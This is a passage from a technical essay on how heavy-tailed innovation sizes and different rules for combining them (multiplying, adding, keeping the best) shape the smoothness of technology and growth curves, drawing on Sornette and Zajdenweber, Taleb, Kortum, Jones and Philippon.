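The principle holds for every positive α, including values above 2, where the variance is finite and the central limit theorem also applies (Vezzani and colleagues). It even holds for some distributions with finite moments of every order. Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005), in *The principle of a single big jump*, define the class it covers, the subexponential distributions, by the condition that P(X_1 + … + X_n > x)/P(X > x) tends to n as x grows, for every n. The class includes power laws, the lognormal, and the heavy-tailed Weibull distributions,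 whose tails fall roughly as e^(−x^k) with k below 1. It excludes the exponential distribution, so if log-gains are exponential, an extraordinary decade comes mostly from many gains that are all larger than usual.

The tail index α determines how large a deviation must be before it typically comes from a single jump. According to Berger and colleagues, every large deviation comes from one jump if α is below 2. If α is above 2, moderate deviations come from many innovations together, and only the more extreme ones come from one jump. In that case, under mild conditions, the probability of a deviation is close to the sum of the tail of the normal curve and n·P(X > x).

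In the example with α = 3, the ten-year total is 10 ± 0.8. The two terms are equal at a total of around 12.8, or 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Below that, an unusually high total probably comes from many innovations. The normal curve gives a total of 15 a probability of one in two billion, but the actual probability is roughly one in 15,000, nearly all of it from decades with one huge gain. At α = 1.5, even a total of 20, twice the expected value, has a probability of about one in 70.

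A smooth curve is thus weak evidence against rare, very large gains. With α = 3, the normal approximation from the central limit theorem describes nearly every decade anyone will observe, but it is badly wrong about the few in which such a gain occurs.

### Sornette and Zajdenweber's model of research

In 1998, Sornette and Zajdenweber applied this mathematics to the economic returns of research. They suggested that economists find these returns so hard to measure because a few discoveries may dominate any period short enough to study.

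The tail index in their model comes from film revenues. In 1993 the most successful film, *Jurassic Park*, took in more than $868 million worldwide, almost forty times as much as the film ranked hundredth. The revenues of the top hundred films fitted a power law with α = 1.3 ± 0.1. Samples of about twenty top films for each year from 1977 to 1994 gave about 1.5 ± 0.3, and the twenty highest ratios of revenue to budget in 1993 gave 1.55.

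In their growth model, a country spends a fraction f of its national product N on research each year. The product then changes according to

N_t = (1 − f)·N_(t−1) + v_t·c·f·N_(t−1),

where c is the productivity of research and v_t is a Pareto draw with a minimum of 1. The first term subtracts the cost of research and the second adds its return, including the discounted value of all later income from the year's discoveries. When growth is small, the growth rate in a given year is roughly f·(c·v_t − 1). (That approximation treats growth rates as if they were logarithms, which exaggerates the contribution of an enormous year.)

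For a simulated century, Sornette and Zajdenweber chose α = 1.3, f = 1% and c = 1/2, so growth in percent is v/2 − 1. The most likely outcomes are near v = 1, where the country loses about half a percent. It breaks even at v = 2, and 59% of years fall short of that. Growth averages about 1% a year, but only one year in six reaches that rate. The arithmetic supports their conclusion that a few lucky discoveries produce most of the growth. On average, the ten best years of such a century supply nearly all of its net growth, while the other ninety roughly break even. In the single best year, the economy typically grows by about 22%.

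The simulated century also seems to contain economic cycles, with slumps before and after periods of strong growth. These arise by chance, since every year is an independent draw. An economist who fitted a standard model with normally distributed shocks would get very different estimates depending on which decades were in the data.

A second simulation covers 10,000 years with a lower productivity, c = 1/3, at which research costs three quarters of what it returns on average. The upward trend is easy to see, but cumulative returns still fall for long periods, as the scaling law predicts. At α = 1.3, going from 100 years to 10,000 reduces the relative wobble only to about a third, whereas with a finite variance it would fall to a tenth.

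The number of discoveries can also vary. If discoveries arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, as in the compound Poisson model, the yearly return has the same tail index α as a single discovery, and very large returns are λ times as likely as from one discovery. If the yearly number of discoveries instead follows a power law with an index ν below 1, the yearly return has a tail index lower than α. When α is above 1, that index is ν, and extreme years come from an extraordinary number of discoveries. When α is also below 1, the index is the product ν·α, which is lower than either.

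Clustering over long periods has a different effect. If the correlation between the numbers of discoveries in two years falls with the time t between them as t^(−y), with y between 0 and 1, fluctuations in the cumulative return grow as t^(1 − y/2) instead of √t. With y = 0.4, the relative size of the fluctuations shrinks as t^(−0.2), the same rate as for independent gains with α = 1.25. We therefore can't use the rate at which a curve gets smoother to distinguish long waves of modest innovations from a few isolated, very large ones, but we can use the curve's shape, since only the very large innovations produce sudden jumps.

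Sornette and Zajdenweber's figure for α = 2/3 looks too low. They say the largest discovery typically accounts for about a fifth of all the wealth created, regardless of the length of the history. They are right that the length does not matter. But the limit 1/(1 − α) equals 3 here, so the average share must be at least a third, and the full formula gives 48%. The median is about 43%, so reading "typically" as the median does not help. Only about one history in seven has a largest share below a fifth. The correction strengthens their argument, because a single discovery would account for more than twice the share they gave.

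### How much the film data can support

The more serious problem is that research returns may not have a tail index near 1.3 or 1.5. Films and research both depend on talent, money and luck, as Sornette and Zajdenweber say, but their returns can still have different distributions. Films released in the same season compete for audiences and screens, while discoveries often make each other more valuable.

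Other examples from show business would lead to different conclusions. The same paper reports an index of 1 for the number of gold records per singer, and 2.7 for the hundred most successful performers. At 1 the mean is infinite, at 1.5 there is a rough trend, and at 2.7 the variance is finite and ordinary averaging works. Unless there is a reason to prefer films to singers, we can't tell from the analogy which of these regimes research belongs to. Direct measurements of the returns to innovations are a better guide.

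The film estimates are also uncertain. They use only the most successful films and only income from cinemas, although video rentals already brought in about half of total revenue. With twenty films a year, the error in α is about 25%. The paper also acknowledges that, as with patents, a lognormal can be mistaken for a power law. Under a lognormal, the 10,000-year simulation would eventually look much smoother.

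The main simulations draw a single number for each year. Sornette and Zajdenweber justify this by correctly noting that a yearly sum of many discoveries keeps the same power-law tail. But the simulations leave out that the bulk of the sum's distribution is much narrower, relative to its size, than that of a single Pareto draw. The simulations therefore describe a country that makes about one important discovery a year. A country that makes a hundred a year would have 10,000 draws in a century, and with the same α of 1.3, its relative fluctuations would be only about a third as large.

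## Averaging over a limited number of innovations

A technology may have only a few dozen important innovations in its history. The limit theorems describe sums as the number of terms approaches infinity, so we cannot use them to determine whether thirty or three hundred gains are enough to produce a steady trend. That depends on the whole distribution of gain sizes, not just its tail index.

### Taleb's kappa

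Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposed a measure of how well averaging works for a given number of draws. Let M(n) be the average distance, ignoring sign, between a sum of n draws and its expected value. M(n) is finite whenever the mean is, even if the variance is infinite. Kappa compares a sum of n draws with a single draw:

κ(1, n) = 2 − ln n / ln(M(n)/M(1)).

Equivalently, M(n) = M(1)·n^(1/(2 − κ)). For a normal distribution, M(n) grows as √n and κ is 0. If M(n) grows in proportion to n, κ is 1, and the average of n draws is no more stable than one draw. Taleb considers the normal approximation unreliable when κ is above about 0.15.

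The average of 30 Gaussian draws has a typical error of 1/√30, or 18%, of the error of a single draw. For another distribution, the error of the average shrinks as n^(−(1 − κ)/(2 − κ)), so matching that 18% takes

n = 30^((2 − κ)/(2(1 − κ))) draws.

| Distribution | κ | Draws needed to match 30 Gaussian ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 30 |
| Exponential | 0.09 | 35 |
| Student's t, α = 3 | 0.19 | 45 |
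| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.32 | 68 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.63 | 550 |

(Student's t is a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails on both sides. The last row uses κ(1, 100) and the others κ(1, 30). Kappa falls slowly as n grows, so the results are somewhat too high, especially the last.)

Taleb's own numbers are much larger, at 120 draws for Student's t and 543 for the Pareto with α = 3. They come from a shortcut formula that does not follow from his definition of kappa. His exact expression for M(n) in the Student case gives 44 draws.

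Kappa measures the error of an average relative to that of a single draw, but the smoothness of an efficiency curve depends on the error relative to the mean gain. This is why the Pareto distribution with α = 3 has a higher kappa than the exponential but gives a smoother curve. An average of 30 gains typically misses its expected value by 7.5% for the Pareto and 15% for the exponential.

### Lognormal sizes

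A lognormal distribution has a finite variance, so averaging must work eventually. Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, worked out how long it takes. They were interested in electric currents through very thin insulating layers, which vary lognormally from place to place. The scale is set by the squared coefficient of variation, the variance divided by the squared mean:

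C² = exp(s²) − 1,

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The sum of n gains has a standard deviation of √(C²/n) times its expected value, so averaging has hardly begun while n is below C².

When s = 2, C² is about 54. The standard deviation of the total is then 164% of the expected total with 20 gains and 100% with 54. Reducing it to 10% takes about 5,400 gains, or 270 years at 20 innovations a year. When s = 1, C² is 1.7, and about 170 gains are enough to reach 10%.

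The wide lognormal averages out so slowly because most of its range looks like a power law with a low tail index. On a log-log plot of tail probability against size, a power law is a straight line with slope −α, while a lognormal bends gradually downward, so its local tail index rises with size. With s = 2, the local index is about 1.3 at a hundred times the median and passes 2 only at about 1,900 times the median. Only one gain in 12,000 is that large, so a technology with a few hundred innovations will probably never have one.

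The table compares the typical share of the largest gain, defined as before.

| Number of gains | Lognormal, s = 2 | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 16% |
| 200 | 15% | 7% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 3% |
| 20,000 | 1.9% | 1.6% |

Only the Pareto distribution has an infinite variance, but the lognormal total is the more concentrated of the two even with 20,000 gains.

When n is far below C², Romeo and colleagues' formula for the most likely total grows as n^(5/2), which they compare to a power law with α = 2/5. I would not take that index literally: the formula is accurate to within about 30% only for s up to 1.25, where C² is below 4 and hardly any n lies far below it. For wider distributions they offer a cruder formula,

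most likely total ≈ n·m·exp(−1.5·s²/n^0.585),

where m is the mean gain. With s = 2, the most likely total is about a third of the expected total for 20 gains and about three quarters for 200. As with a low tail index, a typical technology progresses more slowly than the average until the large gains have had time to appear.

Taleb notes that the kappa of a lognormal approaches 1 as s grows, and concludes that whether wealth is Pareto or lognormal makes little practical difference. The same seems true of a few hundred innovations with widely spread sizes.

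### Power laws with a cap

Physical limits cap log-gains, and a capped power law has finite variance whatever its tail index. But if gains almost never reach the cap, the cap will almost never affect their total.

Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, turned this into a criterion for tail indices below 2. It depends on n·P(X > cap), the expected number of gains that would have exceeded the cap. If this number is close to zero, the sum behaves as though there were no cap. If it is very large, the sum is approximately normal. For a Pareto distribution the expected number equals one when

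n = (cap / x_min)^α,

so averaging needs n to be well above this value.

The earlier example, with α = 0.7, a smallest gain of 0.1% and 20 innovations a year, gave an absurd 10^38-fold gain within a century. Suppose instead that any draw above a tenfold improvement in efficiency counts as exactly tenfold. On the logarithmic scale, this cap is 2,300 times the smallest gain. Since 2,300^0.7 is about 225, about one innovation in 225 reaches the cap, or one every eleven years. The standard deviation of the total logarithmic gain is 40% of its expected value after 225 innovations and falls to 13% after 2,250.

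*Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process* derives a similar crossover differently, as the point where the standard deviation of the sum becomes as large as the cutoff. In the example, this happens at about 225 innovations.

With a lower tail index, the cap starts to matter with fewer innovations. With α = 1.5 and the same limits, it would take about 110,000 innovations for one to reach the cap. No technology has that many, so in practice the cap has no effect.

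We rarely know where the cap is. When α is low, the crossover is not very sensitive to it. Raising the cap from tenfold to hundredfold increases the crossover from 225 innovations to about 370. But it also raises the mean log-gain, and therefore the expected slope of the curve, by a quarter. Chen and Wang (2024) describe the general problem in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. Bounding a model that has an infinite mean makes the mean finite, but the results may then depend on the bound or even be misleading.

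The estimate also assumes independent gains. *Heteroskedastic Levy Flights* describes capped random walks in which the size of the fluctuations varies, staying high or low for a while. These walks can take considerably longer to become approximately normal. The total gains of a technology that alternates between periods of radical and minor innovation probably would too.

### What the returns to innovation look like

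The best data on the sizes of individual innovations measure their monetary value. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compiled eight data sets on patents, licences, young companies and drugs. For each, they calculated the top tenth's share of the total value. They also estimated the slope of the upper tail from roughly the most valuable quarter of the observations. If the tail is a power law, this slope is its tail index.

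The last column of the table gives C² for a lognormal distribution with the same concentration. The top tenth of a lognormal holds a share Φ(s − 1.28) of the total, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the share determines s and therefore C².

| Data | Observations | Share of top tenth | Upper-tail slope | C² of matching lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 | 420 |
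| U.S. patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 | 105–215 |
| Harvard patent royalties | 118 | 84% | 0.71 | 180 |
| Royalties at six universities, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 | 1,100–2,000 |
| Venture-backed startups (two data sets) | 383 and 670 | 59–62% | 0.90–0.97 | 9–11 |
| Companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 | 11 |
| New drugs (two periods) | 98 and 66 | 48–55% | 1.2–1.4 | 4–6 |

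Taken at face value, nearly all the slopes imply an infinite mean. Chen and Wang cite a 2007 study by Silverberg and Verspagen that also found tail indices below 1 for the financial returns to some innovations. But where Scherer and colleagues had individual observations, the plots were curved, and steeper among the most valuable innovations than in the data as a whole. A lognormal usually fitted best. *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996) had already found profits closer to lognormal than to Pareto in a smaller collection of data.

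Even if a lognormal distribution fits the returns, an investor still faces large risk when C² is in the hundreds. For a portfolio of 100 inventions like the German patents, the standard deviation of returns would be about twice their expected value, and with 1,000 inventions it would still be 65% of the expected value. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, concluded that even large numbers of projects leave substantial variability. They therefore advised against judging a technology programme by its many failures, since its value depends on relatively few big successes. Drugs are much easier to diversify, since the standard deviation for a portfolio of 100 would be about 20 to 25% of the expected value.

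So in money terms, innovations resemble a very wide lognormal, and a few hundred of them are often too few to average out.

### Money returns are not efficiency gains

An innovation's profit depends on how much it improves the technology, the size of its market, and how much of the benefit its owner can keep. Simulations by Scherer and colleagues suggest that the last two factors matter a lot.

In the simplest simulation, every project had the same profit potential, but it had to succeed technically, reach the market and then earn an adequate return. The average probabilities for these steps were 57%, 65% and 74%, taken from earlier studies of industrial research. The top tenth received only 24% of the profits, far less than in any of the real data.

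A richer model added races between firms, advantages for the first to enter, price competition and obsolescence. When profit potentials were spread evenly over a range, the top tenth of innovations received about 27% of the profits. When the potentials followed the very unequal sizes of American manufacturing industries, the share rose to 45–55% in otherwise identical runs. Unequal markets can therefore account for the concentration seen in drugs, but none of the simulations came close to that seen in patents.

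As a rough calculation, suppose profit is the product of three independent factors: the technical gain, the market size and the share the owner keeps. The variance of log profit, s², is then the sum of the variances of the factors' logarithms. For the German patents, s² is about 6.0. If the technical gain accounted for a third of that, C² would be 6.5 for technical gains, compared with 420 for profits, and the technical gains of 650 innovations would average out as well as the profits of 42,000. The one-third is only an illustration, since the data do not separate the three factors.

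Measuring innovations in money can also understate the largest gains. At constant output, an innovation that makes production 5% more efficient saves 4.8% of costs, and a tenfold improvement saves 90%. The second saving is only 19 times as large as the first, although the log-gain is 47 times as large. Market sizes differ by much more than this, so the distribution of profits is probably still wider than the distribution of log-gains.

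Counting new products avoids the problem of market size. In *Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts*, Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues (2026) followed the products of French manufacturing firms over about a decade, using a classification with some 4,500 categories. Most firms add nothing in a typical year, while a few add many products at once. Fewer than 5% of firms create over 76% of new products. These bursts appear at every level of detail in the classification and remain when the sample excludes firms that belong to business groups or open new plants, so mergers and relabelling are unlikely to explain them.

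Among firms that start with a single product, the number of new products has a tail index of about 2.4. For revenue per product, the index is 1.24. The counts therefore have a finite variance, while revenue appears to have an infinite one. This fits the idea that markets make the tail heavier, although the number of new products doesn't measure efficiency either.

Berlingieri and colleagues also built a growth model in which one idea can lead to many products. In their benchmark case, rare but broad ideas produce the same long-run growth as frequent but narrow ones if the average rate of product creation is the same. But the model has a continuum of products, so luck averages out by assumption.

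Averaging over a finite number of bursts leaves some random variation. The French data cover about 22,000 firms a year, and the model's estimates imply roughly 2,250 bursts among them. If no burst exceeds 100 products, chance alone would make the yearly number of new products vary by about 3%. In a single field with 50 bursts a year, that number would vary by about 20%.

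## Adding gains, multiplying them or keeping only the best

Profits, revenue and product counts can have different tails even when they describe the same innovations. Even the right tail would not be enough to predict an efficiency curve, because the curve also depends on how innovations combine. If the three innovations from the earlier example, with gain factors of 1.05, 1.2 and 3, multiply together, they raise efficiency from 1 to 3.78, and the largest supplies 83% of the log-gain. If each instead adds a fixed amount to the level (0.05, 0.2 and 2), efficiency rises to 3.25 and the largest supplies 89% of the increase. If they are rival designs for the same part, engineers keep only the best one, so efficiency rises to 3 and the other two contribute nothing.

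So "heavy-tailed" tells us little about a curve until we know which quantity has the tail and which of these rules applies.

### Multiplying

The logarithm of a Pareto gain factor is exponentially distributed, with mean 1/α and a finite variance. The logarithm of efficiency therefore obeys the ordinary central limit theorem for any α, even if the gain factors have no finite mean.

For a given number of innovations, α does not affect how smooth the log curve looks. The relative wobble is √2/√(λT) for every α. The largest of n log-gains makes up on average (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n of the total, also for every α. That share is 37% for seven innovations and 3% for 200.

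The tail index does affect how many innovations it takes to produce a given amount of progress. The running example, with 20 innovations a year and exponential log-gains averaging 0.05, is equivalent to Pareto gain factors with α = 20. At α = 0.7 the average log-gain is 1.43, a factor of about 4, so seven innovations give the same expected total of 10 over a decade. The total is then 10 ± 5.3 instead of 10 ± 1.0. The curve is much rougher, but only because there are so few innovations. At that rate, the technology would have had 200 innovations after about 290 years, and its log curve would be as smooth in relative terms as the running example's is after ten years.

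The heavy tail of the gain factors makes the level of efficiency vary widely across possible histories. With α = 2, the average gain factor is 2, so 20 innovations raise efficiency about a millionfold on average. The median increase is only about 19,000-fold, since the average is pulled up by a few histories with extremely large gains. With α = 0.7, average efficiency is infinite after a single innovation.

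Jumps dominate a log curve only if the log-gains have a low tail index, which is a much stronger assumption than a low tail index for the gain factors. If gain factors are Pareto-distributed with α = 1.5, a hundredfold gain is 32 times as rare as a tenfold one. If log-gains are Pareto-distributed with α = 1.5, a hundredfold gain is only 2.8 times as rare as a tenfold one, and a ten-thousandfold gain is another 2.8 times as rare as a hundredfold one.

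### The growth of research in logarithms

This distinction changes the long-run behaviour of Sornette and Zajdenweber's model of research, in which a country's yearly return to research is a Pareto draw v with α = 1.3. With their parameters for the simulated century, national product changes each year by a factor of 0.99 + 0.005v. This factor has a power-law tail, but its logarithm, ln(0.99 + 0.005v), is what adds up over the years. Sornette and Zajdenweber replaced the logarithm with 0.005v − 0.01, arguing that growth is at most a few percent a year. That holds in nearly every year, but not when v is very large, and those years matter most in their model.

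| Draw v | How often a larger draw occurs | Approximate log growth | Exact log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | once in 49 years | 0.09 | 0.086 |
| 200 | once in 980 years | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | once in 19,600 years | 9.99 | 2.40 |

In the last row, the economy grows elevenfold in a year, but the approximation gives about 22,000-fold growth. The approximation fails for draws above about 200, where the exact log growth has an exponential tail with a mean of 1/1.3, or 0.77. The variance of log growth is therefore finite.

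Integrating over the distribution of v gives an average log growth of 0.78% a year, compared with 1.17% under the approximation. The higher figure is the right growth rate for national product averaged over many imagined histories, but it is too high for the long-run growth of any one country. With the lower productivity that Sornette and Zajdenweber used for their 10,000-year simulation, the correction halves the average, from 0.44% to 0.22%.

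The exact yearly standard deviation in the first case is about 5.4%, so total log growth is 0.78 ± 0.54 over a century and 78 ± 5.4 over 10,000 years. Relative to total growth, the standard deviation falls to a tenth of its earlier value, while the scaling law for α = 1.3 suggested a fall to only a third.

Their description of a single century still holds. Only about one century in ten contains a draw above 200. The largest draw in a typical century is about 46, for which the approximation gives log growth of 0.22 and the exact value is 0.20. Over a hundred years, the exact process is nearly as jumpy as the approximate one, and averaging smooths it out only after several thousand years.

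### Adding

Suppose instead that each innovation adds an amount to the level of efficiency that does not depend on the current level. If innovations arrive at a constant rate and the amounts have a finite mean, then by the law of large numbers the level itself grows along a straight line. Percentage growth therefore falls as the level rises, and the curve flattens on a log scale.

A heavier tail doesn't prevent the flattening. If the added amounts have a tail index α below 1, the level typically grows as t^(1/α), which is faster than linear but much slower than exponential. At α = 0.5, for example, it grows as the square of time. For added amounts to produce a steady exponential trend, either the amounts or the number of innovations must grow exponentially.

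When gains add, it also matters whether we measure output per dollar or dollars per unit of output. The choice makes no difference when gains multiply, because the logarithm of one measure is the negative of the logarithm of the other. Suppose a solar module costs $1.00 per watt and every innovation saves five cents per watt. The first innovation cuts the cost by 5%, the tenth by 9%, and the nineteenth by half, from ten cents to five. On a log scale, progress speeds up until the twentieth innovation brings the cost to zero, so five-cent savings cannot continue that long. If each innovation instead added the same number of watts per dollar, progress on a log scale would slow down from the start.

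The best evidence for addition concerns whole economies. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output that hours worked and capital do not account for. If US productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That was 2.5% growth at first and 1.25% once the level had doubled, so what economists call a productivity slowdown may just be a straight line. To test this, Philippon fitted the equation

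average yearly increase = b·A^φ,

where A is the current level of productivity. Exponential growth requires φ = 1 and additive growth requires φ = 0. With increases over ten-year periods, the estimate of φ was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.16.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared forecasts from the additive and exponential models, letting each model's trend drift over time. They gave the additive model a prior probability of 10%, and US data from 1890 to 2022 raised its weight to nearly 100%. Its mean squared error at a ten-year horizon was 0.068, against 0.158 for the exponential model. The additive model also forecast better in 22 of 23 countries. The results for China, which they tested separately, were ambiguous.

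The strength of this evidence depends on how the models treat volatility. *Report likelihood ratios*, a LessWrong critique of an earlier version of Philippon's paper, finds that US data since 1954 are about 50 times as probable under additive growth as under exponential growth. But percentage growth has also become less volatile since 1954, which an additive model with constant noise already predicts. Once both models allow for a steady decline in volatility, the ratio falls to 1.56, which would move someone from even odds to a 61% probability of additive growth. Jones and colleagues later let volatility shift up to three times in both models, and the additive one still received nearly all the weight. However, they could not reject models that curve upward less strongly than an exponential.

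Over centuries, the case for pure addition is weaker. Philippon finds that the yearly increase jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The last jump was about ninefold, from 0.46% to 4.2% of the 1930 level, and came with the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine. Such innovations change the slope of the line instead of adding one step to it. In Philippon's long-run model, gains add up within an era, and each year there is a small probability that a new era begins, with a slope proportional to the level already reached. The LessWrong critique also tested additive and exponential models on the long British series. With the same number of breaks in each, the exponential model fit better by a factor in the thousands, although the critic warns against taking the exact figure seriously.

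Philippon uses a thought experiment to argue that additive growth is plausible. If growth were exponential and the productivity surge of 1930 had come twenty years earlier, US productivity today would be 58% higher and output per hour twice as high. Under additive growth, productivity would be only about 10% higher, which Philippon finds far more believable. Additive growth may be right for an economy, where an advance in one industry often does nothing for others, but it is hard to apply to a single technology whose progress has long followed a straight line on a log scale. If efficiency had risen a thousandfold by constant additions, its percentage growth would have fallen a thousandfold too, which would be easy to notice.

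### Keeping the best

Many innovations replace an earlier solution, and an inferior solution is worth nothing once a better one exists. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) builds a growth model on this idea. Researchers sample possible production techniques, each with a random efficiency, and a technique is a breakthrough only if it beats the best one so far, so breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances. Kortum wanted to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

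If K is the number of techniques sampled so far and their efficiencies are Pareto with index α and minimum 1, the best efficiency grows roughly as K^(1/α), just like the largest gain in a sum. When K grows exponentially at rate g, the best efficiency grows at the rate

g/α.

If researchers sample the same number of techniques every year, K grows in proportion to time and the log curve flattens. Muth's single-component model is the special case α = 1, since a uniformly distributed cost means a Pareto-distributed efficiency. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) derives a related result for skills, in which growth depends on how many novices the best experts train and on the tail of the initial skill distribution.

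Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives a general theorem from which the fluctuations follow. (This is Charles Jones, not Callum Jones of the paper on additive growth.) Write Z for the best of K draws. The chance that a new draw beats Z, multiplied by K, approaches an exponential random variable ε with mean 1, whatever continuous distribution the draws come from. For Pareto draws this gives K·Z^(−α) ≈ ε, and therefore

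ln Z ≈ (ln K − ln ε)/α.

The first term is the trend. The second term has a constant standard deviation of π/(α√6), or about 1.28/α, whereas the standard deviation of a sum of independent gains keeps growing.

For example, if the number of draws grows by 4% a year and α = 2, the trend is 2% a year. Each new draw sets a record with probability 1/K on average, so 0.04·K new draws a year produce 0.04 records a year, or one every 25 years. Each record raises log efficiency by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1/α = 0.5, and 0.04 × 0.5 gives the 2% trend. One record in ten improves efficiency more than threefold, and about one fifty-year period in seven has no record at all.

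On a chart this looks like a staircase, much like the compound Poisson model with rare, large gains. But if jumps of this size came at times unrelated to past progress, the typical deviation from trend would be 1.4 after a century and 2.8 after four centuries. When only the best is kept, it stays at 0.64, because a large jump makes the next one less likely. After a record three times as large as the last, a new draw is only a ninth as likely to set another record, and sampling has to grow for 55 years before the yearly chance of a record recovers. Engineers who speed up when progress falls behind a target would produce the same kind of stability, so tests for accumulating errors can't distinguish that explanation from keeping the best, which doesn't require anyone to have a target.

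One can't infer the tail index from the trend either. With α = 4 and draws growing by 8% a year, efficiency also grows by 2% a year, but records come every twelve or thirteen years, their average log-gain is 0.25, and the spread around the trend is half as large.

Records in sport and biology offer a partial check. *Records in a changing world* gives the chance of a record in a given period as the number of new draws divided by all draws so far, which is constant if the draws grow exponentially. In an early application to the Olympics, Yang estimated that the population of athletes grew by about 8% between Games. That growth would produce a record in a given event only about once in 13 or 14 Games, far less often than records actually fell. The growing number of athletes therefore can't fully explain the records, and abilities, training or equipment must have improved too. The same may be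 true of engineering, where better tools can shift the whole distribution from which researchers draw.

*On the records* (2017) tests whether the waiting times between records are exponentially distributed, as they should be if the number of draws grows exponentially. All but one of its data sets from evolution experiments fit. But the compound Poisson model also has exponential waiting times, so this result doesn't show that evolution keeps only the best of a growing number of independent draws.

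A single search with a low tail index is too jumpy to explain a smooth curve, but many searches together can explain one. Suppose an economy has n products, each with its own independent search and α = 2. If people spend an equal, fixed share of their budget on each product, overall efficiency depends on the average of the logarithms. Its deviation from trend is 0.64/√n, which is about 6% for 100 products and 0.6% for 10,000. Jones averages over a continuum of products, which removes the randomness altogether. If overall efficiency depends instead on the average of the levels, the power-law tail matters again, because with α = 2 the levels have infinite variance across products and a few exceptionally efficient products can dominate the average.

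### Combinations and thin tails

Kortum's result seems to need a Pareto tail. If the draws have an exponential distribution, with P(X > x) = e^(−θx), the best of K draws grows only as (ln K)/θ. Exponential growth in K then makes the level rise linearly over time, so its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

Jones found that a Pareto tail is unnecessary if the number of draws grows fast enough, and that combining ideas could make it grow that fast. Suppose a technology is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients. There are 2^N recipes, so 20 ingredients allow about a million and 40 allow about a trillion. Doubling the ingredients squares the number of recipes, which doubles ln K and so doubles the efficiency of the best recipe. If N grows by 2% a year, efficiency eventually grows by 2% a year too. If the draws are normally distributed, the best recipe improves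 as the square root of N, and growth is 1% a year.

How quickly a tail thins can be measured by the percentage by which P(X > x) falls when x rises by 1%. For a Pareto distribution, this percentage is always α. Jones shows that combinations produce steady exponential growth exactly when, for large x, the percentage grows as a power of x, as it does for the exponential distribution (in proportion to x) and the normal (in proportion to x²). The lognormal's tail is too heavy, so combining ingredients makes the growth rate itself rise without limit. The tail of the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, is too thin, so the level grows only linearly.

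Unlike Kortum's model, this one can produce a smooth curve from a single search. With exponential draws, successive records differ by 1/θ on average, so the percentage gain shrinks as the level rises. With 20 ingredients and 2% growth in N, a record comes about every three and a half years and improves efficiency by about 7%. A little over a century later, with 200 ingredients, nearly three records come each year, and each improves efficiency by about 0.7%. The trend is the same, but the typical deviation from it has fallen from 9% to 0.9%.

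Jones used patents to compare this prediction with Kortum's, in which the flow of breakthroughs is constant. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits a constant flow. But by 2019 they received 186,000, and the US patent office granted 390,000 in total. Changes in patent law explain some of that increase. A separate measure identifies breakthrough patents by how novel their text was and how closely later patents resembled them. It rose about fourfold between 1900 and 1980, before the main legal changes, though most of that growth came before 1950. Patents are a poor substitute for a count of records, but this evidence favours a growing number of innovations over a constant one.

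Two of the model's assumptions are hard to accept as they stand. The first is that draws are independent, although recipes that share most of their ingredients presumably perform alike. Jones expects the result to survive if such correlations fade quickly, but did not work this out. The second is that researchers can evaluate an astronomical number of recipes. Jones replies that they can dismiss most bad ones at a glance, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. That is reasonable for obvious failures, but it means that researchers know a lot about a recipe before they try it, which the model leaves out.

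Jones also found that a constant number of draws a year produces exponential growth when the logarithm of efficiency is Pareto with α = 1. The log level then rises in proportion to time, but with shocks so large that they have no finite mean. Jones regards this case as an illustration of the method, not as a realistic model of growth.

The table lists the curve for each combination of rule and tail. Innovations arrive, or researchers draw, at a constant rate unless the first column gives a different rate.

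| Combination rule | Location of the tail | Resulting curve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Gain factors Pareto, any α | Straight log line, with ordinary averaging |
| Multiply | Log-gains Pareto, α between 1 and 2 | Log line that straightens slowly |
| Multiply | Log-gains Pareto, α below 1 | Staircase on a log scale, however long the record |
| Add | Added amounts with a finite mean | Straight line in the level, flattening log curve |
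| Add | Added amounts Pareto, α below 1 | Level grows in jumps, typically as t^(1/α); log curve flattens |
| Keep the best, draws grow exponentially | Efficiencies Pareto, any α | Log staircase with a constant spread around a straight trend; smooth after averaging over many products |
| Keep the best, draws grow exponentially | Efficiencies exponential | Straight line in the level, flattening log curve |
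| Keep the best, ingredients grow exponentially | Efficiencies normal or exponential | Straight log line that gets smoother with time |
| Keep the best, ingredients grow exponentially | Efficiencies lognormal or Pareto | Log curve that bends upward without limit |
| Keep the best | Log efficiencies Pareto, α = 1 | Log level rises in proportion to time, in very large jumps |

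## How smooth measured technology curves are

The most direct test of these models would use a complete list of a technology's innovations, with the log-gain of each. Almost no such lists exist, so researchers have mostly studied the curves instead. Some measure how widely yearly changes scatter around the trend, and others look for jumps.

### Cost records of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected whatever yearly cost or price series they could find, 66 in all, most of them from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They then kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical records stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. The other 14 include transistors, hard disks, solar modules, DNA sequencing, milk and Japanese beer.

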